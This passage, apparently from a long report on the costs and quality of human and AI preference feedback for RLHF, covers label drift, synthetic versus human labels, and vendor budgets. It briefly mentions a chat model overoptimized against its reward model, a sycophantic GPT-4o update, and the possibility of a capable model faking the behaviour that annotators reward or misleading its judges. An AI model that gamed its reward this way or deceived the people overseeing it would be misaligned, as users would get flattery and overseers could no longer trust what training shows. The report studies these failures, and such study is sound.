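| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

One reward model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on a batch collected a month later. Harder comparisons can't explain the whole drop, because retrained models did well on the same later batches. On live conversations between annotators and characters, accuracy on new batches was even lower, between 50% and 55%. The retrained models stayed accurate on older batches, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

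In a trial with users, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with one trained on older prompts.

Repeatedly collecting fresh labels did not prevent overoptimization. For version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. On internal conversations, the reward models' win rate was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta released the version anyway, and engagement depth fell 2.9%. The team then capped the reward model's win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, and the next three versions did better. That cap is based on a handful of releases of one entertainment product, so other developers would have to find their own.

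Lambert, who also worked on RewardBench 2, admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though Meta's results and the PPO experiments both support it. Answers from the current policy are not enough alone, however, because two samples from one policy may be too alike to teach the reward model much. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) argues that variety among the candidate answers is also crucial. Developers can also choose which pairs to label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers tested their reward model against carefully verified human labels, then collected labels for more pairs like the ones it got wrong.

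### Warning signs

A single sign often has more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a check that can tell them apart.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model often fails when the shorter answer is right | Annotators favour length | Have trusted judges relabel a sample of those pairs |
| Accuracy is good on old comparisons and near 50% on new ones | Stale labels, or a change in how annotators judge | Have annotators repeat some old pairs; if their choices hold, retrain on current answers |
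| The reward-model score rises while human judges see no improvement | Overoptimization | Compare earlier checkpoints, then label the answers that the reward model overrates |
| The win rate rises on one kind of conversation and falls on another | Labels cover too narrow a range of prompts | Ask people to compare both versions on each kind |
| Emojis, headings or stock phrases suddenly increase | Annotators reward a style | Count the feature in preferred and rejected answers |
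| Annotators agree less with every batch | Answers are closer in quality, or standards have drifted | Measure agreement again on a fixed set of old pairs |
| The training annotators like the new policy and fresh judges do not | A habit that the annotators share | Ask both groups to explain the same choices, and check the facts |

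## Dividing a budget between human and AI labels

Most of these checks lead to collecting more labels, which developers can buy from people or generate with a language model. AI labels cost so much less that developers need to know how much each source improves the policy for the same money. Earlier studies usually compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which doesn't tell them this.

### What the same money buys

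*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. In a synthetic pair, a language model writes the prompt and both answers, and a second model chooses between them. The researchers trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs with DPO. The two tasks were helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts.

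They priced a human pair at $1.30. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the text, and a 32-billion-parameter judge voted 32 times on each pair. At commercial rates, this cost $0.0102 for a pair of conversations and $0.0194 for a pair of summaries. The votes made up about 99% of the cost.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
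| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 1.27 million | 670,000 |

The synthetic figures in the last row are only calculations. The researchers generated about 105,000 conversation pairs and 110,000 summary pairs. They used the $13,000 budget only for human data, and their largest synthetic budget was $1,000.

An AI judge then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in existing test sets. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching for unfinished answers as a simple warning sign.

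HelpSteer3, the best human source, barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000, which buys fewer than 800 pairs. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize before training, and training it on 230 human pairs reduced its win rate from 41% to 20%. The win rate recovered at about 6,000 pairs and reached only 53% with 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600.

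The source of the human data also mattered. Training on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, made all three models less helpful. HH-RLHF did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test questions came from HH-RLHF.

### How far the result reaches

The study compares whole datasets, so the difference in results may not come from the labels. In the first stage of training, models given synthetic summaries learned to imitate a recent language model, while those given human data learned to imitate summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. The annotators may have chosen well between two summaries that were both worse than what a recent model would write.

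The AI judge is another weakness, especially on summaries, where the evidence against human data is strongest. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and a second AI judge agreed with the first 66% of the time.

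The judge's instructions may also have favoured the synthetic data. They required a summary to be concise before the judge considered its accuracy, which gave short summaries a better chance of winning. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, and those trained on human data wrote 213. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless count the shorter answers as evidence that length alone doesn't explain the synthetic advantage.

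The price of $1.30 comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. It covers their pay but not recruitment or checking. However, a lower price wouldn't change the result much. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a project that paid $0.67 per human comparison. At that price, 10,000 pairs cost $6,700, still more than six times the largest synthetic budget. The study doesn't measure what expert labels are worth, because it used only the general part of HelpSteer3 and left out the comparisons by programmers and scientists.

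All the models were small, and a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote every synthetic answer. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this caused the plateau, since more pairs written and judged by the same models add less and less new information. A stronger model for writing answers might reach a higher plateau, or the same one at a different cost.

The synthetic price also excludes the cost of creating the writer and judge models. Both had already learned to follow instructions, probably in part from human answers and comparisons. A developer who can download them free is right to ignore that expense. But the study can't show that AI labels make human feedback unnecessary, because earlier human feedback probably helped make the AI labels good.

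### Putting people where the AI judge is wrong

Synthetic data gives a quick start and human data keeps improving the model, but when Banerjee and colleagues combined them on a $13,000 budget, almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. They spent 95% to 99% of the money on human pairs. Even at 99%, the remaining $130 bought 12,700 synthetic conversations, compared with 9,900 human ones from the rest of the budget. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures scored 52% to 56%, below both pure sources.

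They combined the data without asking which pairs most needed a human judgment. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft project, start with AI labels and send people the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the developers train a reward model on its labels.
2. For each pair, they calculate the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label.
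3. They trust the labels with large positive gaps, reverse those with large negative gaps, and ask people to label doubtful pairs in between.
4. They train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and then repeat the process.

Suppose GPT-4o correctly rejects unsafe advice about rice in nine pairs but prefers it in a tenth. A reward model trained on all ten will probably score the tenth pair the other way, so that pair will go to a person. If GPT-4o prefers the unsafe advice every time, the reward model learns the same mistake, and its scores don't send any of the pairs to a person. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. Developers should check many more of these labels on subjects where a shared mistake could hurt someone.

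With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1.30 per label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for the whole dataset.

These savings are probably overstated, because no new annotators took part. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and the researchers first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries). They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, but it also made the labels easy for a reward model to learn and meant that every "human" label counted as correct. Real annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs, which are the pairs this method sends them.

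The researchers also trained policies with DPO on the same pairs but with different labels. The table shows their win rates against the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
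| All human, with the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were nearly as useful as the original human labels on the same pairs. This suggests that the large gap on summaries in Banerjee and colleagues' study came mostly from the answers rather than the labels, and that replacing AI labels with ordinary crowd labels throughout a dataset achieves little.

Choosing the right examples for humans to label was not enough by itself. In a separate test, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the researchers neither counted human labels four times nor removed doubtful AI labels. With both steps, it rose to 87.7%. A few thousand corrections have little effect if many more AI labels still contain the same mistakes.

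*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025) that predicts how well a reward model would perform under different ways of dividing the pairs between human and AI labels, then uses the one with the best prediction. Its experiments covered reward models and best-of-n selection, but not DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Using human labels to teach the AI judge

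Human labels can also serve as examples for an AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. People verified a small set, and for each new pair the researchers retrieved similar verified pairs and included them in the AI judges' instructions. A reward model trained on the results then helped filter the remaining pairs without further human work.

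In an experiment on one round of this process, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score 0.9 points above what AI judges achieved alone.

The quality of the human work mattered a good deal. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model that initially scored 71.0. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. With written guidance for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also search the web, run code and consult AI assistants, it was 3.2 points. The researchers had already found differences of up to 0.6 points between the three sets, so the 0.4-point gain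 may not be real. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to dismiss, and is some of the best evidence that careful labels are worth more than quick ones.

AI-only filtering achieved almost nothing in the Skywork study, while purely synthetic data greatly improved the models in Banerjee and colleagues' study. The starting points probably explain the difference. Banerjee and colleagues began with models that had no post-training, whereas the Skywork researchers began with a competent reward model. AI labels can cheaply bring a weak system up to a reasonable standard, but improving it further seems to require information the AI judge lacks.

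The Skywork researchers also relabelled their verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators had AI tools and guidance written by language models, so methods that used the same help were likely to agree with them. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that guided AI judges are more accurate than people. It does suggest that AI judges need the most help on subjective questions, where people without tools beat them by 13 points.

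### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers can also save money by choosing more informative pairs of answers to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answered each prompt, and a reward model estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was. The system then picked two answers for labelling and retrained the reward model on those labels.

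The best selection rules paired answers that were likely to differ widely in quality. One rule sampled plausible scores from the reward model's estimates and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better average results across four benchmarks than training on 60,000 random pairs. Rules designed to pair the two best answers did worse than random selection, because two good answers give DPO little to learn from.

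Training a reward model took more data. Matching the results from the original dataset of about 60,000 pairs required about 40,000 of the selected pairs, a saving of about a third rather than five-sixths. Random pairs also worked fairly well, probably because a reward model has to score many kinds of answer.

An AI judge supplied all the labels, so the study shows how many labels a developer can save, but not how human annotators would perform. At $1.30 per pair, labeling 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 would save $65,000. At one cent per pair it would save only $500, and the cost of generating 30 answers to every prompt could cancel that saving. Selection is therefore most valuable when labels are expensive. But when two answers differ greatly in quality, the better one is usually easy to identify, so such pairs seldom need an expert.

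One baseline used no judge and always preferred the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to the answer from a version with 0.6 billion. DPO on these pairs raised the average benchmark score by 13.7 points, slightly more than the best selection rule (12.7). For common tasks, a developer may therefore not need to buy human or AI labels. But the reward model trained on these pairs did far worse than one trained on random pairs, and the advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO.

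### Example answers or comparisons

Before buying comparisons, developers should check whether example answers would help more. Raghavendra and colleagues divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between example answers and comparisons, in more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

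With fewer than 1,000 training examples, using only example answers worked best. With more, the best mixture usually contained more comparisons than example answers, often three times as many. On three of the tasks, 5,000 training examples, a quarter of them example answers, worked as well as 20,000 with three-quarters example answers.

Leaving out example answers completely was a mistake. In mathematics, the untrained model often replied with just a number, and DPO discouraged it from changing that habit much. Spending less than 10% of the budget on worked solutions fixed the format and improved later results by 15% to 20%. A developer whose starting model already answers questions properly has less need for this step, but may still need it for an unfamiliar format.

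The best division also depends on price. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison. If an answer costs $1.00, spending a tenth of a $10,000 budget on answers buys 1,000 of them, and the rest buys about 13,400 comparisons. Someone with $500 should probably buy only answers. This helps explain why a few hundred human pairs helped Banerjee and colleagues' models so little.

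### What AI labels inherit

An AI judge applies the same instructions to every pair, so a mistake in them can affect every label. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a good summary should match the style of the original post. Banerjee and colleagues told their evaluation judge to give no weight to the poster's tone. A summary in the poster's own voice could therefore win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, even if the same model judged both times. Xu and colleagues also told GPT-4o to choose an answer even if both seemed equal, so its labels include forced choices, like those of human annotators who can't declare a tie.

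AI labels also reflect the judge model's biases, which tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text from the judge's own model family. Developers can shuffle the order of the answers, and they can evaluate with a different model family, as Xu and colleagues did when they chose Claude to judge policies trained on GPT-4o's labels. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better.

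As with human annotators, repeated votes remove only random error. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, 92% of the judge's votes on an average conversation pair agreed with its final choice, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is right. If 92% of the votes on a pair would go one way, the majority of five votes will go the same way more than 99% of the time. Using five votes instead of 32 would cut the price of a conversation pair from about 1 cent to 0.2 cents, and the developer could spend the savings on human checks.

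Combining AI judges from several model families, as the Skywork researchers did, can reduce biases specific to one model, but it can't remove biases that all the models share, which they may have learned from similar human feedback. Only judgments from outside these models can reveal the shared biases, so even a developer who trains entirely on AI labels should pay people to label a test set.

### A procedure for dividing the budget

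Developers should spend the first part of the budget on that test set. At $1.30 each, 400 comparisons cost about $520, and collecting several opinions per pair costs more. If the AI judge agrees with trusted people about as often as those people agree with each other, AI labels are a reasonable default. Developers should check agreement separately for each kind of question, since a judge that is good on average may be poor on food safety.

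They can then calculate what each human correction costs:

cost per wrong label avoided = extra price of a human label / (AI error rate − human error rate)

Suppose an expert label costs $10 more than an AI label, the AI judge is wrong on 10% of food-safety pairs, and the expert is wrong on 3%. Avoiding one wrong label then costs $10 / 0.07, or about $143. If developers can find pairs where the AI judge is wrong 40% of the time and the expert is still wrong on only 3%, the cost falls to about $27. They might pay either price to keep dangerous advice out of the training data, but not to correct a slightly awkward sentence.

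The table suggests starting points. The dollar thresholds are rough, because they come from small models and crowd prices.

| Task | Up to about $1,000 | About $10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Code or mathematics with a reliable checker | Automatic checks | Automatic checks, with people judging clarity |
| Everyday conversation and summaries | AI labels for training, people for the test set | The same, with people correcting likely AI mistakes |
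| A company's tone or policy | An AI judge shown examples labelled by staff | The same, with trained contractors for difficult cases |
| Advice that could cause serious harm | Experts, on a narrow range of questions | Experts for every risky kind of pair, AI labels for style |
| What a community finds acceptable | A small representative sample | A larger sample, keeping the share on each side |

After the first round of training, trusted judges should compare the new policy with the old one. If AI labels are still improving the policy, the developers can buy more cheaply. Once the improvement stops, they should look at the remaining mistakes before spending more. If the answers in the pairs are all poor, a stronger model should write new ones. If the answers are good but the AI judge chooses badly between them, the developers should next pay for labels from people who can choose better.

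## What a feedback programme costs, and whether to spend more

Annotators' pay is often the smaller part of what good labels cost. Developers who budget only for pay can run out of money before they find out whether the labels help.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose the developers of the cooking assistant want 20,000 comparisons, each comparison takes six minutes, and annotators earn $30 an hour. Each comparison then costs $3. These figures are invented, but the wage is about what *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article from The Verge, reports for the platform of Surge AI, a large data vendor.

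| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 20,000 comparisons | $60,000 |
| Second and third opinions | Two extra labels on a fifth of the comparisons | $24,000 |
| Gold questions | Equal to a tenth of the comparisons | $6,000 |
| **Annotators' pay** | | **$90,000** |
| Vendor's share | A third of the price | $45,000 |
| Discarded batches | A fifth of the work delivered | $34,000 |
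| Instructions and staff | One researcher for six months, at $25,000 a month | $150,000 |
| Software | | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$329,000** |

The first labels account for less than a fifth of the total. The staff cost is a guess, but someone has to write the instructions, answer annotators' questions, choose the gold questions and test the reward model. The vendor's share is based on better evidence. Mercor, another large vendor, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents.

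The number of annotators matters even though it does not change the pay. With 50 annotators, each works 60 hours and answers 40 gold questions, which is about enough to decide whom to keep. With 200, each answers only ten, which is enough to detect little besides guessing, and the gold questions still cost $6,000.

The $24,000 for extra opinions is harder to justify, because the same money could buy another 8,000 comparisons with one label each. Meta's experience with its chat characters suggests that second opinions are more useful in a test set than in training. The developers could keep some of the unanimous pairs for testing and study those that split the labellers to find gaps in the instructions.

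Expert labels would change the budget far more than any of these choices. If each comparison took an expert 15 minutes at $80 an hour, the first labels alone would cost $400,000.

### Buying from a vendor

Lambert's example of a smaller preference-data contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. That is roughly three times what the cooking developers would pay their vendor. He doesn't give the number of comparisons, but on the same assumptions about pay and margin, the contract would buy about 11,000 hours of work. That is enough for 46 people working full time for six weeks, who would produce about 110,000 labels.

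Buyers hope that the data will visibly improve their model by the fourth or fifth week, but a team buying feedback for the first time may not be able to train and test quickly enough on this short schedule to learn from the early batches. Lambert describes such teams reaching the last weeks and having to keep collecting labels on answers from models they don't trust. A team that saves money on staff and test software before signing a contract can therefore waste much of what it spends on the contract.

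Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Vendors tend to favour large or famous customers, and they often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data or models trained on it. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data is probably never used in a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the work. Many new teams avoid this cost by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

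A small buyer can limit the damage by asking for a paid pilot, the right to stop after the pilot, and the right to reject batches whose accuracy on gold questions falls below an agreed level. It should negotiate permission to publish at the same time, since it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

### What the laboratories spend

Most published figures for spending on human data come from vendors or leaks. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), a Time article, reports an estimate that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on this data, and that these budgets are growing. The estimate comes from Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, which sells such data. He is well placed to know, but he benefits if the market looks large.

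Vendors' sales make his estimate plausible but don't confirm it. *Feeding the machine* gives reported 2024 revenues of more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale. Five laboratories spending $1 billion each in 2025 would have spent $5 billion, more than twice the two vendors' combined 2024 revenue. Growth, other vendors and the laboratories' own data teams could account for the difference.

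Mercor's accounts provide a firmer figure for 2026. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the company's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Those companies therefore paid this one vendor about $560 million in six months.

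An estimate for the whole industry is less useful. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN article by Gold, cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who valued the industry at $17 billion or more. It is unclear whether the figure means annual sales or the value of the companies.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate from Forbes that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, or $83 million each on average. Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It excludes Chinese vendors and the laboratories' own staff, so we can't conclude that Chinese laboratories spend a twelfth of what American ones do.

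### Labels, rubrics and training environments

None of these totals measures what developers spend on RLHF, because vendors sell rubrics and training environments as well as preference labels. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge can use to grade many answers. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results.

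| Product | What the buyer can do with it | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Train a reward model on one more comparison | $0.67 to $1.30 at crowd rates |
| Expert rubric | Grade repeated attempts at a task | No standard price; experts earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour |
| Task for a training environment | Let a model practise and receive a score each time | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
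| Replica of a website or application | Run many such tasks | About $20,000 to $300,000 |

The task and replica prices come from Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI. At those prices, the $90,000 that the cooking developers pay their annotators would buy 45 to 450 tasks. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell to other customers.

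The products can overlap. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint, then pay consultants and designers to write the rubric for a good slide deck. According to ChinaTalk, environments make up part of the half-billion dollars that Chinese laboratories spend with American vendors, but nobody has published the share. Barber and Denain repeat a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

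Demand has shifted towards the more expensive products. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, quotes a Mercor vice-president who remembers when data workers marked stop signs in photographs. Later they chose between answers, and now people with doctorates write solutions and grading criteria. Some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100.

Spending on preference labels could therefore be flat or falling while the totals rise. A developer who cites the $1 billion estimate to justify a larger RLHF budget may be citing money spent mostly on other things.

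### The argument for investing more

The case for spending more on feedback needs four premises:

1. The trained model's behaviour depends on the quality of the feedback.
2. Money and effort can improve that quality.
3. The next dollar does more good here than in compute or AI labels.
4. Developers would otherwise spend too little.

The premises need separate evidence. For example, feedback could matter a great deal, but buying more could still be a poor use of money if a developer already has enough.

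### Does feedback quality change the model?

The quality of human feedback does affect RLHF, but the label-flipping experiments showed that some errors matter much more than others. The case that quality matters is strong for systematic mistakes that labellers share, and fairly weak for occasional carelessness.

In a position paper based on qualitative analysis, Yeh and colleagues argue that alignment research concentrates on algorithms and training objectives and often underestimates the importance of data. They want better collection, cleaning and checking of feedback, and point out that people's preferences change over time and depend on context. They identify real faults in the labels, but do not measure how much fixing them improves a model.

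Some alignment researchers make the broader claim that outer alignment can be seen as a data-quality problem, though others have disputed this since 2022. Outer alignment means training on an objective that favours the behaviour people want, which these researchers separate from getting a model to keep behaving that way in new situations. On their view, the objective would be right if the data always favoured aligned over unaligned behaviour, but if errors in the data gave an unaligned policy the higher score, training would push the model towards that policy.

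Ordinary mistakes might be just as dangerous as errors on tasks that are too hard for people to judge, which attract much of the worry. Suppose researchers had a perfect method for supervising a model that knows more than its annotators. If the annotators skipped half the steps, the model could turn out as badly as if the method did not exist.

The right kind of quality control depends on how much feedback an alignment method needs. Researchers could check 500 judgments themselves, whereas five million would require a large workforce with managers, gold questions and audits. Deciding which kind to develop now therefore requires an estimate of how much feedback will eventually be needed for alignment.

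Critics reply that calling this a data problem explains very little. A perfect dataset might produce an aligned model, but nobody can collect one, so a solution has to work with labels that people can afford and get right. The critics would choose the data, the model and the training method together. Defenders answer that debate and similar proposals still train on rewards, and would also fail if the judgments behind those rewards were poor enough. Both points seem right, since labels have to be affordable as well as accurate.

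Another objection is that good judgments in training don't guarantee good behaviour in new situations, which defenders accept as a separate problem. A further objection is that a model that is already very capable before alignment training might learn to fake the behaviour that annotators reward.

The most important objection for a budget is that capable models may need very little alignment data because they already understand what people mean. Some researchers hope a few hundred hours of feedback will be enough. Three hundred hours from experts at $80 an hour would cost $24,000, as much as the extra opinions in the invented budget. If those researchers are right, developers should buy a small amount of excellent feedback rather than expand the usual contract.

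### Can money improve the feedback?

The clearest evidence that spending more can improve feedback comes from the Skywork researchers, whose annotators produced far more useful labels when they had guidance and tools. Xu and Malkin's experience with two crowdwork platforms suggests that higher pay alone is less reliable.

People who sell training tasks describe a similar limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer laboratory complained that it's hard to find people to oversee the work, and hard to make sure that contractors don't just use language models.

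For the cooking developers, $25,000 more would pay for another month of a researcher's time or about 5,600 more labels at the vendor's price. The researcher's time is probably the better purchase if nobody has read through the disagreements in the existing labels.

Some disagreements remain however much a developer pays. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. Its chief executive told Gold that the work was difficult because people find different things funny, and that it needed experts who understood humour in different places. Hiring more comedians from the same magazine would not have provided that range of expertise.

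硅星人Pro reports that model developers now calculate returns on the data they buy and run ablations, in which they train with and without a dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted vendors after finding their data in disorder.

### Is feedback the best use of the next dollar?

This premise has the least support. InstructGPT compared the cost of RLHF favourably with that of a larger model, but the comparison used 2022 prices and concerned whether to use RLHF at all. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data was better value on small budgets, and that human data became better value on larger budgets only in some cases.

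Developers could also spend the money on training with automatically checkable rewards. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that reinforcement learning worked best in fields where these rewards are available, like coding and mathematics. A developer who mainly wants a model to improve in those fields may have little use for more preference labels.

Compute and data can also make each other more valuable. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each reinforcement learning task. Raising the price of a task from $200 to $600 would increase the combined cost by 15%, from $2,600 to $3,000. The better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 15% more from it. This is a good argument for well-made tasks, but it doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because a reward model learns from thousands of them together.

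Data's small share of total spending, which advocates sometimes point to, doesn't show that it needs more money. A small amount may already be enough, in which case spending more would not improve the results. To show how small the share is, Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. The companies differ in size, but compute clearly costs far more.

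In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the pretraining text of 64 language models, assuming 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. Even at that wage, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the models. They were concerned with what developers owe to the people who wrote the text. They did not price feedback or estimate how much a model would improve with better text, so their estimate does not settle whether to spend more on feedback.

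A developer can estimate whether more labels would help its own project before buying them. It trains one policy on half of its existing labels and another on all of them, then asks fresh judges to compare the two. If the judges hardly notice a difference, doubling the number of labels again will probably achieve little. About 800 comparisons, which cost $2,400 at $3 each, are usually enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. To test the quality of labels rather than the quantity, the developer can have experts relabel a few thousand pairs and compare policies trained on the old and new labels.

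### Would developers otherwise spend too little?

Leading laboratories may neglect some kinds of human data, although Mercor's growth makes it hard to argue that they neglect it in general. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable, which favours office tasks with a clear result. Users who never discover that an answer misled them don't complain or cancel, so a developer gains little revenue by paying someone to catch the error. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, although a test would have cost very little compared with training the model.

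Developers may also hold back from spending more on feedback because rivals can get the same data. In March 2026, a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes from Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Outsiders don't know how much training data the hackers took. If such thefts became common, developers would have less reason to pay for data that their competitors could buy for a fraction of the cost.

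Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* describes legal resale, in which vendors sell standardized datasets to several customers at high margins. Each buyer gets less of an advantage, but several buyers share the cost, so vendors can afford to make datasets that no single customer would pay for.

The premise is most convincing for feedback that nobody owns. Lambert says that no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) propose a shared alternative to the private collections of large laboratories, drawing on open-source software and citizen science. Users would give feedback to specialized models that improve for them, and the feedback would also go into a common pool.

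A shared pool of feedback could help small developers and people whose languages or needs attract little commercial interest. But preference labels go out of date, sometimes within a month, as Meta found. Volunteers may also reward flattery, and someone could deliberately submit bad labels. The pool would probably be most valuable as a source of test questions, instructions and documented mistakes, which stay useful longer than comparisons between old models' answers. Somebody would still have to pay for moderation and checking.

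### Limits that better feedback cannot remove

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) separates problems that better RLHF could reasonably address from those that require other methods. Careless annotation and poor selection of annotators are problems of the first kind, and spending more on training, time and recruitment should help with both.

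"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" argues that people's inability to judge difficult tasks well, and models' ability to mislead them, are a fundamental limit. The experiments with critics and fact-checkers suggest that AI assistance may push this limit back, but it doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. The paper also argues that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things.

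Even perfect rewards during training would not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because the policy may meet situations that training did not cover. In the cooking example, flawless labels about rice would not ensure that the assistant acts safely when someone connects it to an oven. The developers would do better to spend money on testing the connected system and limiting what it can switch on than on another batch of comparisons.
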